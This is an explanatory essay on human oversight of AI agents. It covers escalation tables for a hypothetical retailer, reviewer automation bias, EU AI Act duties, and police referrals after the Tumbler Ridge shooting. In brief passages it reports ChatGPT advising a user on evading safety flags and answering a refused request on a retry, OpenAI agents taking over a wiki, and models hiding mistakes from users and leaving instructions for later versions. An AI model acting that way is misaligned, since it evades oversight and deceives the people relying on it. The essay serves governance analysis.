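| Take a product off sale | Product-safety officer on duty | Head of product safety |
| Stop all the agents | Engineer on call, or product-safety officer on duty | Head of engineering and head of product safety together |
| Keep a product off sale against the product team's wishes | Head of product safety | Chief executive, in writing |

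Stopping something requires less seniority than restarting it, because a mistaken stop loses some sales and annoys customers, while a dangerous kettle left on sale overnight may burn someone.

"Stop" also needs a definition. If the agents only stopped replying, the customer with the scalded wrist would have nobody to tell. At the retailer, stopping the agents should mean that they take no further actions, customers see a telephone number, and the reviewing model continues to check incoming messages for injuries. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency, likewise advises in its guide to human oversight that a system should have a mechanism for immediate deactivation and a continuity plan for the work it was doing.

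The right to overrule a product team is the hardest to put into practice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues interviewed recruitment and banking professionals for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* and found that they saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. Similarly, a safety officer who reports to the head of kitchen appliances may hesitate to withdraw the best-selling kettle in December. The officer should report to someone else, and the product team should be able to appeal only after the kettle is off sale.

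### Hand-over and cover at night

A hand-over to a person can come too late to be useful. In 2018 a self-driving car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, although a human operator was formally in charge throughout the drive. The Parliament Magazine recounts that the car had driven itself for just under 20 minutes, long enough for the operator to stop supervising it, and alerted the operator only 0.2 seconds before the collision.

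The retailer's deadlines must therefore leave the officer time to read the case and act on it. If a tier 1 alert waits in a queue for nine of its ten minutes, the officer will phone the customer without having read what happened. The alert should include the product, the customer's number and the sentence that triggered the check, so that the officer can start from those.

Cases also get lost between shifts. When one safety officer takes over from another, the outgoing officer should name each open case and the incoming officer should accept it in the system. Until a case is accepted, the outgoing officer remains responsible for it and its deadline.

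The authority to decide should belong to the role, so that whoever is on duty at three in the morning can take a kettle off sale without waking the buyer responsible for it. The refunds desk doesn't need night cover, but with a deadline of four working hours, a refund held late on Friday may wait until Monday. The agent should tell the customer about this possible delay.

### When nobody answers

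The retailer can choose the default on silence for each kind of case by asking three questions in order.

1. Can the case wait for an answer without serious harm? If so, the system waits and passes the case to the next person.
2. If it cannot wait, would the action reduce the danger, or be limited in effect and easy to undo? If so, the system proceeds and tells a person what it did.
3. If neither is true, the system refuses and says so at once.

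| Case | Cost of waiting | If the action is a mistake | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| A $640 refund | The customer is annoyed | The money is probably gone | Wait |
| Withdrawing a kettle after a second scald | Another customer may be burned | The shop lists it again in the morning | Proceed |
| 40 heaters at a price that ends at midnight, on a card the bank has queried | The offer expires | The heaters are gone | Refuse |

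Waiting and refusing both keep the heaters in the warehouse. But if the retailer tells the customer at 11 p.m. that it won't accept the card, the customer can still try another one instead of waiting and finding out after the offer has ended.

The questions concern reversibility and impact, the two measures *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) uses to sort actions for approval. Anthropic's Claude Code ends the process if the classifier in its auto mode has refused too many actions and the agent is running without a screen on which to question the user. OpenAI now also pauses activity when a flag cannot be dismissed.

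The system should never release a payment because a reviewer hasn't responded. If it did, a refunds desk that fell behind would in effect approve everything, and a thief could cause this by sending hundreds of requests at once. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) lists flooding attacks on human reviewers among the problems that earlier research has established.

A smaller risk is that the facts change before the reviewer answers. A customer may accept a replacement on Saturday, before an employee approves the refund on Monday. The gate should therefore test the refund again after the approval, as it did with the $740.

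### How well people review

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI system's help. They were less likely to correct its wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort, or when they already viewed AI favourably. The retailer should make sure that refusing a refund doesn't require a longer form than approving one.

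People also ignore machines that are right. Gaudeul and colleagues, mostly at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), tested this with 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. First, 528 members of the public did timed sums and played a game in which they decided how much borrowed money to return. The researchers trained models to predict how well each person had done. A "generic" version's inputs included gender and nationality, which a "fair" version left out.

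The professionals then chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of these applicants, and earned money according to how one of the applicants they chose had performed. Of the 1,411 professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 saw the fair model's grades and 477 saw the generic model's. Those who saw grades also saw how each characteristic had affected the grade, and knew whether the model considered gender and nationality.

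The professionals followed the fair and generic models equally, but neither closely. Even when a model put one applicant two grades ahead, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the model. But the models still changed their choices. Professionals who decided alone favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, the preference for women disappeared, but the nationality bias did not shrink. With the generic model, which favoured men and Germans, they discriminated against women and Italians. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, but their oversight still didn't remove the generic model's discrimination.

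Approval fatigue, which sets in when people must approve a long series of requests, is a different problem. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported earlier. The company doesn't describe how it counted, so the rise may not mean that people have become less careful.

A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness. If only one request in 100 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99% of them. How people avoid the prompts is better evidence. Among Claude Code's users, 62% had at some point switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time. An operator who widens the agent's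 permissions because users keep approving its requests may be mistaking tiredness for trust.

Experiments that include known bad actions are more informative. The paid testers in Anthropic's study refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. People did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), where 34 participants approved or refused an agent's actions one at a time. Each participant saw seven actions that went further than the task required, and together they refused 142 of the 238, or about 60%. This was an exploratory analysis of a small group, but the gap between the studies is wide, and fatigue can't explain most of it because Anthropic's testers missed most of the commands even early in a session. According to the safety report, the strength of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and people's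 accountability for the result.

The same experiment tested whether people could avoid the prompts by writing their own permission rules in advance. Among the first 94 participants, those who wrote rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who judged each action. The rule-writing group had only 16 people, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 40 points.

### Green's argument, and a reply

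Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidance papers and other official documents that call for human oversight of algorithms in government. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, 14 stress human discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". He argues that these policies share two flaws.

The first is that people can't do what the policies require. Police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode an algorithm's advice to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more severely than white defendants with the same score. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Green traces the problem to the task itself, because an agency adopts an algorithm that predicts better than its staff and then asks the same staff to judge the predictions.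 An In-Mind overview of the psychology also reports that people working with an AI system rarely do better than the system alone.

The second flaw is that if oversight doesn't work, requiring it makes a faulty system look safe and shifts the blame to the person overseeing it. Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending, provided that they also used their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score has no purpose if it isn't allowed to change any decision. In Detroit, police arrested an innocent man after a false facial recognition match, and the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed sloppy investigators.

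Official guidance can still encourage this shift of blame. In its *Human in the loop documentation* (2026), the State of Oregon sensibly asks agencies to record what people must review, who may review it and who gives final approval. But it also wants each reviewer to be able to say, "If this is wrong, it's on me — and I'm okay with that." Saying this may make reviewers more careful, but an employee who has only the bare "Approve?" prompt would be accepting responsibility for something they couldn't check.

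Green concludes that if an algorithm needs frequent overrides, its owner should improve it or stop using it. He would also require agencies to justify each system in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to get public approval before adopting it.

The usual reply is that oversight works under certain conditions, and that it failed where reviewers lacked them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) asks what must be true of the reviewer for the safeguard to be real, and treats this as an organisational problem first and a screen-design problem second. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents in drug development, says human review may fail because of heavy workloads, incomplete information and badly placed approval steps. It treats review as a control whose timing and effectiveness need testing, like any other control.

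The JRC experiment is a hard test of this reply. The professionals had relevant experience, a financial reason to choose well, an explanation of each grade, a warning about the generic model and complete freedom to override it, but discrimination continued. A defender can answer that some conditions were still missing. Nobody had made the professionals responsible for preventing discrimination, and those interviewed complained that they had no guidance on when to override the model and never learned whether their decisions were right. None of these experiments tests reviewers who have all the conditions at once, so the reply remains a reasonable hypothesis.

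Green's first claim has limits too. Most of his evidence concerns people who second-guess a prediction, often with no better information than the algorithm had. The JRC researchers gave the people and the models in their experiment the same facts. The retailer's reviewers are in a better position, because the refunds desk can open the courier's report and the safety officer can call the customer. Green himself mentions an evaluation in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. His second claim is based on court cases, public statements and the wording of policies. These sources show officials using human oversight to defend systems, but not how many systems the officials would otherwise have rejected.

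Green's position is the safer starting point. An operator should assume that its reviewers miss most errors until it has measured how many they catch, as *VITAL* also requires. In the meantime, the retailer can ask whether it would still run the agent if reviewers missed nine bad proposals in ten. For refunds the answer may be yes, since each mistake costs a limited amount of money. If the agent were advising customers on whether a damaged heater was safe to use, the answer would be no, even with a reviewer approving its advice.

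### What Articles 14 and 26(2) of the EU AI Act require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is about how providers design high-risk systems. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which includes the amendments of July 2026, people must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. The measures must match its risks, its autonomy and its context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable the people assigned to oversight to:

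- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law may waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, migration, border control and asylum work.

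Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). Article 26(5) requires a deployer to suspend use of the system if it has reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk of the kind the Act defines, so somebody in the organisation needs the authority to suspend it. For Annex III systems, the National Law Review gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date for these duties, the same date as for the logging duties.

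Neither article specifies how many errors a reviewer must catch. A bank could train its loan officers, warn them about automation bias and give them an override button, and still get the results that Gaudeul and colleagues found. AESIA's guide, which isn't legally binding, goes further by suggesting that providers build in a mode that produces deliberate errors, so that the operator can see whether its reviewers notice them. It suggests using this mode only in a test environment, because the errors could do real damage in live use.

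Proving that reviewers have authority and support is also harder than it looks. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observes that teams tend to point to an organisation chart and assume that is enough. A chart shows who manages the loan officers, but not whether one of them can reject the system's advice on a busy afternoon without asking permission. A written list of decision rights, with examples from the log of officers using them, would be much better evidence.

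### How decisions change the rule

Employees on the refunds desk learn things about Rule A that the head of finance, who owns the rule, can't see from the accounts. They can pass these on in the reason they record with each decision, if it combines a choice from a short list, which a program can count, with a line of free text for anything the list leaves out.

Suppose the desk reviews 400 held refunds in a month and approves 360, and employees give "courier reported damage" as the reason for 250 of the approvals. The rule may be stopping too many harmless refunds, but the employees may also have learned that a courier's report is a quick reason to click "Approve".

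A second opinion can help to separate the two. The retailer has another employee decide 100 of the cases again without seeing the first decision. Suppose that both people approve 90 and they agree on 86. This sounds like close agreement, but two people who each approved 90 cases at random would agree on about 82. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the most there could be:

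κ = (86 − 82) ÷ (100 − 82) = 0.22

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. At 0.22, the employees barely agree on which refunds to refuse. They both refused three, and each refused seven that the other approved. The retailer should settle what counts as proof of damage before it changes the limit. If the employees had agreed on 98 cases, kappa would be 0.89, and the head of finance would have good grounds to let the payment code release refunds of up to $1,000 when the courier has reported damage. Two tired people can agree by approving everything, so the retailer should also check some of the shared approvals against the photographs.

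Careful reviewers will still disagree sometimes. The reviewers in *Oversight Has a Capacity* judged the risk of 125 agent actions and reached only moderate agreement (Fleiss' kappa of 0.52). The paper concludes that no single correct label exists for such actions. When two of the retailer's employees disagree about a case, the rule's owner should decide it and add it to the rule as an example.

Rule B improves in a similar way. If 30 of last week's false alerts came from customers who had burnt a saucepan, the head of product safety can give the reviewing model this case as an example of what not to flag. Before the new version goes live, an engineer should run it on old conversations, including every confirmed injury, to check that it still flags a customer who burnt both a saucepan and her hand.

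Some overrides should not become rules. In the JRC experiment, the professionals departed from the fair model partly to suit their own preferences about gender and nationality. If the refunds desk refused foreign customers more often, a rule based on its past decisions would make that prejudice permanent and apply it to everyone. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore recommend reviewing overrides for bias. The retailer should compare them by employee and by type of customer before changing anything.

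Reviewers also need feedback on their decisions. The JRC's summary, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases. At the refunds desk, this could be a monthly list of approved refunds that turned out to be fraudulent and refused ones that the retailer paid after a complaint. If the desk still has to refuse a large share of the agent's proposals after several corrections, the head of finance should follow Green's advice and stop the agent from handling refunds above $500.

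## Taking a case outside the company: police, regulators and affected people

When the retailer's product-safety officer takes a kettle off sale, thousands of customers may still have one at home. Someone has to warn them and tell the regulator. If a customer writes to the agent that he is going to kill his wife, someone has to consider calling the police. The retailer's two rules cover none of these steps, because Rule A ends with a payment or a refusal, and the clock for Rule B stops when the officer opens the case.

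### A separate threshold, owner and deadline

A report to the police needs its own threshold because a mistake does more damage, mostly to someone other than the retailer. The retailer can reopen a wrongly closed account the same day, but it can't undo a visit from armed officers. An operator can therefore reasonably close accounts on weaker evidence than it would want before calling the police. But if its written procedure includes only the threshold for closing an account, a reviewer can close one and finish the task without considering whether a person is in danger.

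Reviewers can often close an account themselves but can only recommend reporting a case to the police. The recommendation then goes to managers and lawyers, who also have to think about privacy, publicity and liability. Unless one of them has the authority to decide, the group can discuss the case, fail to agree, and make no decision.

Without a deadline, an unfinished discussion has the same effect as a decision not to report. The people at risk don't know there was anything to report, so they won't draw attention to a missing call to the police the way customers draw attention to a late refund by complaining.

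The retailer could add these lines to its traceability table:

| Case | Threshold | Who decides | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer threatens to kill someone | The threat may be real, even if the customer names no time or method | Safety officer on duty, after calling a lawyer if time allows | 30 minutes | Police |
| A kettle's handle fails and scalds a customer | The same fault could injure other owners | Head of product safety | 24 hours | Regulator, manufacturer, everyone who bought the kettle |
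| The agent sends one customer's details to another | Any disclosure of personal data | Data protection officer | 72 hours | The customer affected and, where the law requires it, the data protection authority |

The 24-hour deadline follows US rules, which generally give a retailer that long to tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission once it has information suggesting a serious defect. The 72-hour deadline is the EU's limit for telling a data protection authority. If a deadline passes without a decision, the case should go to someone more senior. If there is a threat to life, the officer on duty should be free to call the police without waiting for someone more senior.

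### Tumbler Ridge: from a flagged account to the lawsuits

In June 2025, OpenAI had to decide whether to report a ChatGPT user, Jesse Van Rootselaar, to the police. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Van Rootselaar had described scenarios of gun violence over several days. According to a letter to Canada's AI minister from OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, Ann O’Leary (2026), an automated system detected the account, and a human review then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's usage policy and whether to refer the account to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

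About a dozen employees had discussed telling the Canadian police, but accounts differ slightly on who decided against it. Mint, also relaying the Journal, reports that employees who saw the conversations as a sign of real violence argued for telling the police, and that leaders decided not to. Fortune (2026) reports that the staff debated the question and decided not to.

Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026), based partly on chats its reporter reviewed, reports that Van Rootselaar quickly moved to a second account after the ban. ChatGPT told her she could avoid further flags by presenting violent talk as fiction or hypothetical. It also helped with gun parts she was making. In December 2025 it refused one such question for safety reasons, then answered when she tried again. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who return, but O'Leary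 writes that the company discovered the second account only after the shooter's name became public.

On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five pupils and a staff member at the local secondary school before killing herself. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police after learning of the shooting. The public learned of the June decision from the Wall Street Journal 11 days after the attack.

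In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town, and the province's premier called the apology "grossly insufficient". Several families then sued OpenAI in California, as CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooting victims’ families suing ChatGPT parent company in California* (2026) reports. By early September witnesses to the attack had announced 30 more lawsuits, which the premier blamed on OpenAI walking away from mediation, according to Winnipeg Free Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

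The province filed its own suit on 21 September. Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI* lists the accusations as negligence, aiding and abetting a mass shooting, and liability for a defective product. The government has since lost an election, and in CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’* (2026), the departing attorney general calls on the incoming premier to confirm that he will continue the suit.

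These claims do not all have the same standing:

| Claim | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI flagged, reviewed and banned the account, and did not refer it to the police | Established | OpenAI's letter |
| OpenAI found the second account only after the shooting | Established | OpenAI's letter |
| Employees argued for telling the police, and leaders refused | Reported | The Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter |
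| ChatGPT advised the shooter on avoiding flags and on gun parts | Reported | Mother Jones, partly from chats it reviewed; OpenAI did not comment |
| Another person advised and paid the shooter during the last six months | Alleged | A US criminal complaint; the accused has pleaded not guilty |
| One call to the police could have prevented the attack | Alleged | British Columbia's lawsuit |

The last claim may never be settled. The police had dealt with Van Rootselaar before over her mental health, so officers could have combined a referral with what they already knew. But they would still have needed grounds to act on fictional or hypothetical violence. If the six-month period in the US complaint is correct, the alleged help from another person began after OpenAI's decision in June. This makes it more plausible that the first account showed no definite plan, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI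 missed the second account.

OpenAI's threshold required the danger to be imminent as well as credible. The attack came about eight months after the ban, so even a reviewer who foresaw it in June could hardly have called it imminent. Requiring imminence suits emergencies, such as a user who says he is on his way to a school. A slower danger needs another route, such as a second opinion from a threat assessment specialist and a set date for reviewing the case again.

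The ban also cut off OpenAI's best source of information about her. Once an operator closes an account, there is no new activity on it to check, and the user knows the operator is watching. So after a ban for violence, the operator should keep the case open for some months and search for new accounts that the person opens.

### The revised route to the police

Before the shooting became known, OpenAI had described its procedure in general terms. TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’* quotes OpenAI's description of a small trained team authorized to act, including by banning users. If reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", the company might refer the case to the police.

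O'Leary's letter, dated 16 days after the attack, describes looser criteria for referring cases to police. A case can now qualify even if the user never discusses the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. She writes that OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 if it discovered that account today. The company also promised a direct contact with the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks on its automated systems' thresholds.

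According to the letter, OpenAI had begun revising its criteria with outside experts "several months ago", which would have been before the attack. An operator that lowers a threshold should recheck closed cases against the new one. If OpenAI had the looser criteria in place by the winter, a search of its past bans for violence might have found the June account in time, but the letter doesn't mention one.

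OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, sets out the path in more detail:

1. Automated systems flag a conversation or an account.
2. A trained reviewer reads it in context, including any pattern over time, and dismisses it, acts on a violation or escalates it.
3. If the case suggests serious harm in the real world, it goes to a deeper investigation that assesses the risk against structured criteria.
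4. If the conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police.

This gives the last step a threshold, but the post names no deadline for any step and doesn't say who makes the final decision. HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*, a news aggregator's summary of evidence given to a British public inquiry in November 2026, reports that OpenAI's head of strategic risks policy said experts on the legal team make the judgement. The summary gives the wrong month for the Tumbler Ridge shooting, so its other details need confirmation too.

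Whether a case is referred can depend on which team decides. At a meeting in the summer of 2025, staff from several departments went through about ten cases to agree on criteria. Mint reports that the investigators wanted to notify the authorities far more often, while the legal team, reportedly echoing Altman's view, argued for more privacy. The operator should expect its investigators and lawyers to weigh the same case differently. The person who decides should hear both and record the reason for refusing a referral as carefully as the reason for making one.

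### What the number of referrals can show

The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI used to refer about 15 to 30 cases a year to law enforcement. OpenAI says it made over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026. At that pace it would make more than 800 a year, over 26 times the top of the earlier range. The two figures come from different sources and may not count the same things, but the difference is so large that counting probably doesn't explain all of it.

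The increase is consistent with the looser criteria, but it could also reflect more users, more violent conversations, better detection or fear of lawsuits. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI did not give figures for an earlier quarter, the number of users or conversations, or the number of arrests or charges.

Two invented sets of figures show how little the total reveals:

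| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Real threats among all users | 250 | 4,000 |
| Referrals | 200 | 200 |
| Referrals that concerned a real threat | 180 | 40 |
| Precision | 90% | 20% |
| Recall | 72% | 1% |

In the first set, OpenAI would be catching most threats and rarely referring innocent people. In the second, it would be missing nearly all threats, and four in five of its referrals would be mistaken. The published total is the same in both, so an outsider also needs the number of false referrals to calculate precision, and an estimate of the threats that were never referred to estimate recall. The number of flagged cases would help with the recall estimate. If reviewers referred 200 of 400 flagged cases, the important errors are probably in the automated detection. If they referred 200 of 400,000, someone should reread a sample of the 399,800 they set aside.

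"False referral" also needs a definition. A user may make a sincere threat and never act on it, or the police may find no crime but get help for someone who is suicidal. The operator should decide in advance which of these referrals count as false, and ask the police what happened in each case.

OpenAI says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and it supports this with links to two news reports. One concerns a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The man spent 54 days in detention, and it may yet emerge in court that the referral saved a child. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that OpenAI handed over only what the man typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators could not tell from the referral whether the man had proposed a plan or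 taken up ChatGPT's suggestion. He left detention on 13 August, so he must have been arrested around 20 June, before the third quarter began, and this referral is not one of that quarter's 200.

OpenAI has published more informative figures about another check. According to The Indian Express's *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026), its new classifier for images of child sexual abuse flagged 48% fewer images in early tests while finding the same number of abusive ones, so each flag was about twice as likely to be right. The figures don't include the share of flags that were correct, but they show that reviewers' work fell with no loss of detection.

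OpenAI may publish more about violence in the Community Safety Report it has promised to release every six months. The first report, due in early 2027, will cover the second half of 2026 and include data on how well the safeguards work. Rijo notes that the company has not committed to publishing any particular statistic, such as referrals by country.

### Anthropic's referrals

Police have also received conversations from Anthropic's Claude. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office* counts at least three since August 2026:

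| Conversation | How it reached the police | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 11 August, San Antonio: questions about shooting at a nearby elementary school | The FBI alerted local police | Arrest of a 22-year-old on a felony charge |
| 14 August, San Francisco: a threat against Anthropic's chief executive from a user who said he had bought a rifle | Anthropic notified the police | No arrest and no charge |
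| 26 September, Florida: a threat to "shoot up" a sheriff's office, and a message about a new gun the next day | Anthropic's human review team reported it | Felony charge on 30 September; arraignment set for 2 November |

In the Florida case, the criminal charge came four days after the threat. The arrest report describes a process much like OpenAI's, in which software looks for threatening content and people review the more severe cases. The woman described the conversation as a diary, and the charge does not establish her guilt.

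Anthropic has published less than OpenAI about when it refers a case. Its privacy policy, effective on 10 September 2026, allows disclosure to law enforcement if the company believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent "serious harm to any person or to property". That wording is broader than OpenAI's because it includes property and doesn't require the harm to be imminent. But the policy permits disclosure without requiring it, so a reviewer couldn't use it to decide which cases must go to the police. Anthropic's report on government requests covers emergency requests from the authorities (none in the second half of 2025) but not referrals the company makes on its own initiative, so outsiders can't compare its referral rate with OpenAI's.

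### Missed threats and mistaken reports

One argument for reporting more often is that a mistaken report does less harm than a missed one. A police visit to a harmless teenager is frightening, but the family recovers, while a shooting can't be reversed. The police can also find out things that the operator can't, such as whether the user owns a gun or has threatened a neighbour. A reviewer who won't report until the conversation alone proves intent may be waiting for evidence that only an investigation could produce.

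But most people who describe violence to a chatbot will never commit any. Suppose 10,000 users a year write something that would worry a reviewer, and five of them will attack someone. Reporting all 10,000 would send the police to 9,995 people who were not going to hurt anyone. OpenAI's leaders reportedly declined to report a Texas teenager who role-played shooting his classmates and uploaded a map of his school and pictures of himself with a gun. As far as the employees who spoke to the Journal know, he has not been violent. This doesn't prove the decision was right. Someone with a one-in-twenty chance of attacking usually won't, but that risk would still justify calling the police.

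OpenAI also argued that an unannounced police visit can distress a young person and their family. Privacy also matters for safety, because if people expect a chatbot to report them, some will stop mentioning violent or suicidal thoughts and will get neither a referral nor advice to seek help.

Too many reports can make the police less effective. LBC's *Police would be ‘inundated’ if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears* covers evidence given to the Southport Inquiry, which is examining the murder of three girls in 2024. YouTube's head of UK public policy told the inquiry that reporting every piece of hate speech the site removes would be impractical. The inquiry's barrister doubted that the police would be uninterested. YouTube has an obvious interest in not having to report more, and hate speech is a much wider category than threats to kill.

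Child protection provides better evidence. An investigator testified in a New Mexico trial that false claims from Meta's AI were taking up time needed to find real abusers, according to CBS News' *Some Maryland Instagram, Facebook users say Meta A.I. wrongly flags accounts*. Meta supplied more than half of the 20.5 million reports that the US clearing house for such cases received in 2024. OpenAI currently makes about 200 referrals a quarter, spread over several countries, which is very unlikely to overwhelm anyone.

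The public also hears more about missed warnings than about false referrals. A missed warning before a massacre leads to years of news coverage and lawsuits, while a family visited needlessly by the police will often prefer to keep quiet. Companies that respond mainly to publicity will probably report too little before a disaster and too much after it. Publishing the rate of false referrals would give them some reason to avoid those too.

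On the evidence so far, OpenAI's old threshold for referrals was too high. The company would now refer the case it once declined to refer, and 15 to 30 referrals a year was very few for a service with hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI has not published the figures needed to judge its present threshold.

A company can sometimes alert someone close to the user instead of calling the police or telling no one. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that since July 2026, parents who have linked their account to a teenager's get an alert if OpenAI deactivates the teenager's account over violence. In April OpenAI also announced plans to let adults name a trusted contact who can receive a notification. A parent can check a bedroom for a gun without a warrant. But the parent may also be the person in danger, as Van Rootselaar's mother was,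 so the reviewer must be able to skip the alert.

### Reports that the law requires

For some incidents the law sets the threshold and the deadline. Three laws apply to AI specifically:

| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers of high-risk systems | Developers of frontier models, the largest general-purpose ones | Developers of frontier models |
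| What they report | Serious incidents, such as a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | "Critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone | Safety incidents |
| Recipient | The market surveillance authority where the incident happened | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The state |
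| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the RAISE Act follows on 1 January 2027. Article 73 depends on the high-risk rules that the Digital Omnibus postponed, so operators in the EU should check when it starts to apply to them.

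Article 73's reporting deadlines run from when the provider becomes aware of the incident, but the provider must report sooner if it establishes a likely causal link between the system and the harm. It may send an incomplete first report and add to it later. The provider must then investigate, and until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect the search for causes. An engineer who quickly fixes a fatal fault and overwrites the old version could therefore break the law, even if they meant well.

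Under Article 26(5), even an operator that only uses someone else's high-risk system must immediately inform the provider of a serious incident, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The operator therefore needs the provider's emergency contact in the traceability table before an incident occurs.

None of the three laws would have required OpenAI to report the Tumbler Ridge account, even if they had applied in Canada in June 2025. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, and an ordinary ChatGPT conversation isn't one. SB 53 covers events such as loss of control, injuries resulting from a stolen model, and catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Its protections for employees who raise concerns cover catastrophic risks, so they would probably not protect a reviewer who went to the police about one user. The operator therefore has to write its own rule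 for threats by individual users.

### Telling other organisations and the public

An AI system can also affect an outside organisation that doesn't know about it. OpenAI delayed telling Australia about access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Until the affected agency learns of such access, it can't search its own logs, close the route or warn patients. The time limit for notifying it should therefore run from when the operator's staff first suspect the access, and their first message need only include what they know so far.

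OpenAI had no public standard for disclosing lesser incidents until September 2026. That month, outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on the site, which had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. OpenAI had known about the episode but chose not to disclose it because, the company said, it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour OpenAI had already reported.

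In a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*, OpenAI conceded that it was "past time" to define when and how it shares such incidents. The existing categories were not enough, because a company that reports only security breaches would leave out an agent that writes thousands of messages on a stranger's website without breaking into anything.

The framework followed on 16 September, along with six reports, according to a Reuters story carried by The Standard (2026). Employees can flag a possible incident, and OpenAI's safety and alignment teams investigate it and decide whether to publish. OpenAI aims to publish reports before it can fully explain the behaviour. The six cases included models that hid mistakes from users and models that left instructions for later versions of themselves. The oldest case dated from October 2025, so the public waited up to 11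 months for the reports.

This gives employees a defined way to flag cases and makes specific teams responsible for deciding whether to publish them. The wiki episode apparently had neither. But the teams are still inside the company, and the news report mentions no appeal for an employee whose case they decide to keep private. OpenAI also warns that the six reports are not a full account of known cases and don't show how often such behaviour occurs. A yearly count of the cases employees flagged and the cases the teams published would let outsiders see how many flagged cases the company keeps private.

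### Appeals to a person

People affected by a check also need a way to reach someone inside the company. An operator may be wrong to ban a user or refuse a refund, and the user often knows a fact that was missing from the check.

Meta announced in March 2026 that it would give AI more power to judge which accounts break its rules and handle appeals, and it later laid off thousands of staff, including people who did that work. *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (Constantin, 2026) relays a New York Times report about a couple whose English-teaching business, run from Portugal, had nearly a million followers. Meta flagged their accounts for deletion over fraud and deception. They appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told them they could not request another review. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition calling for explanations and human review of appeals.

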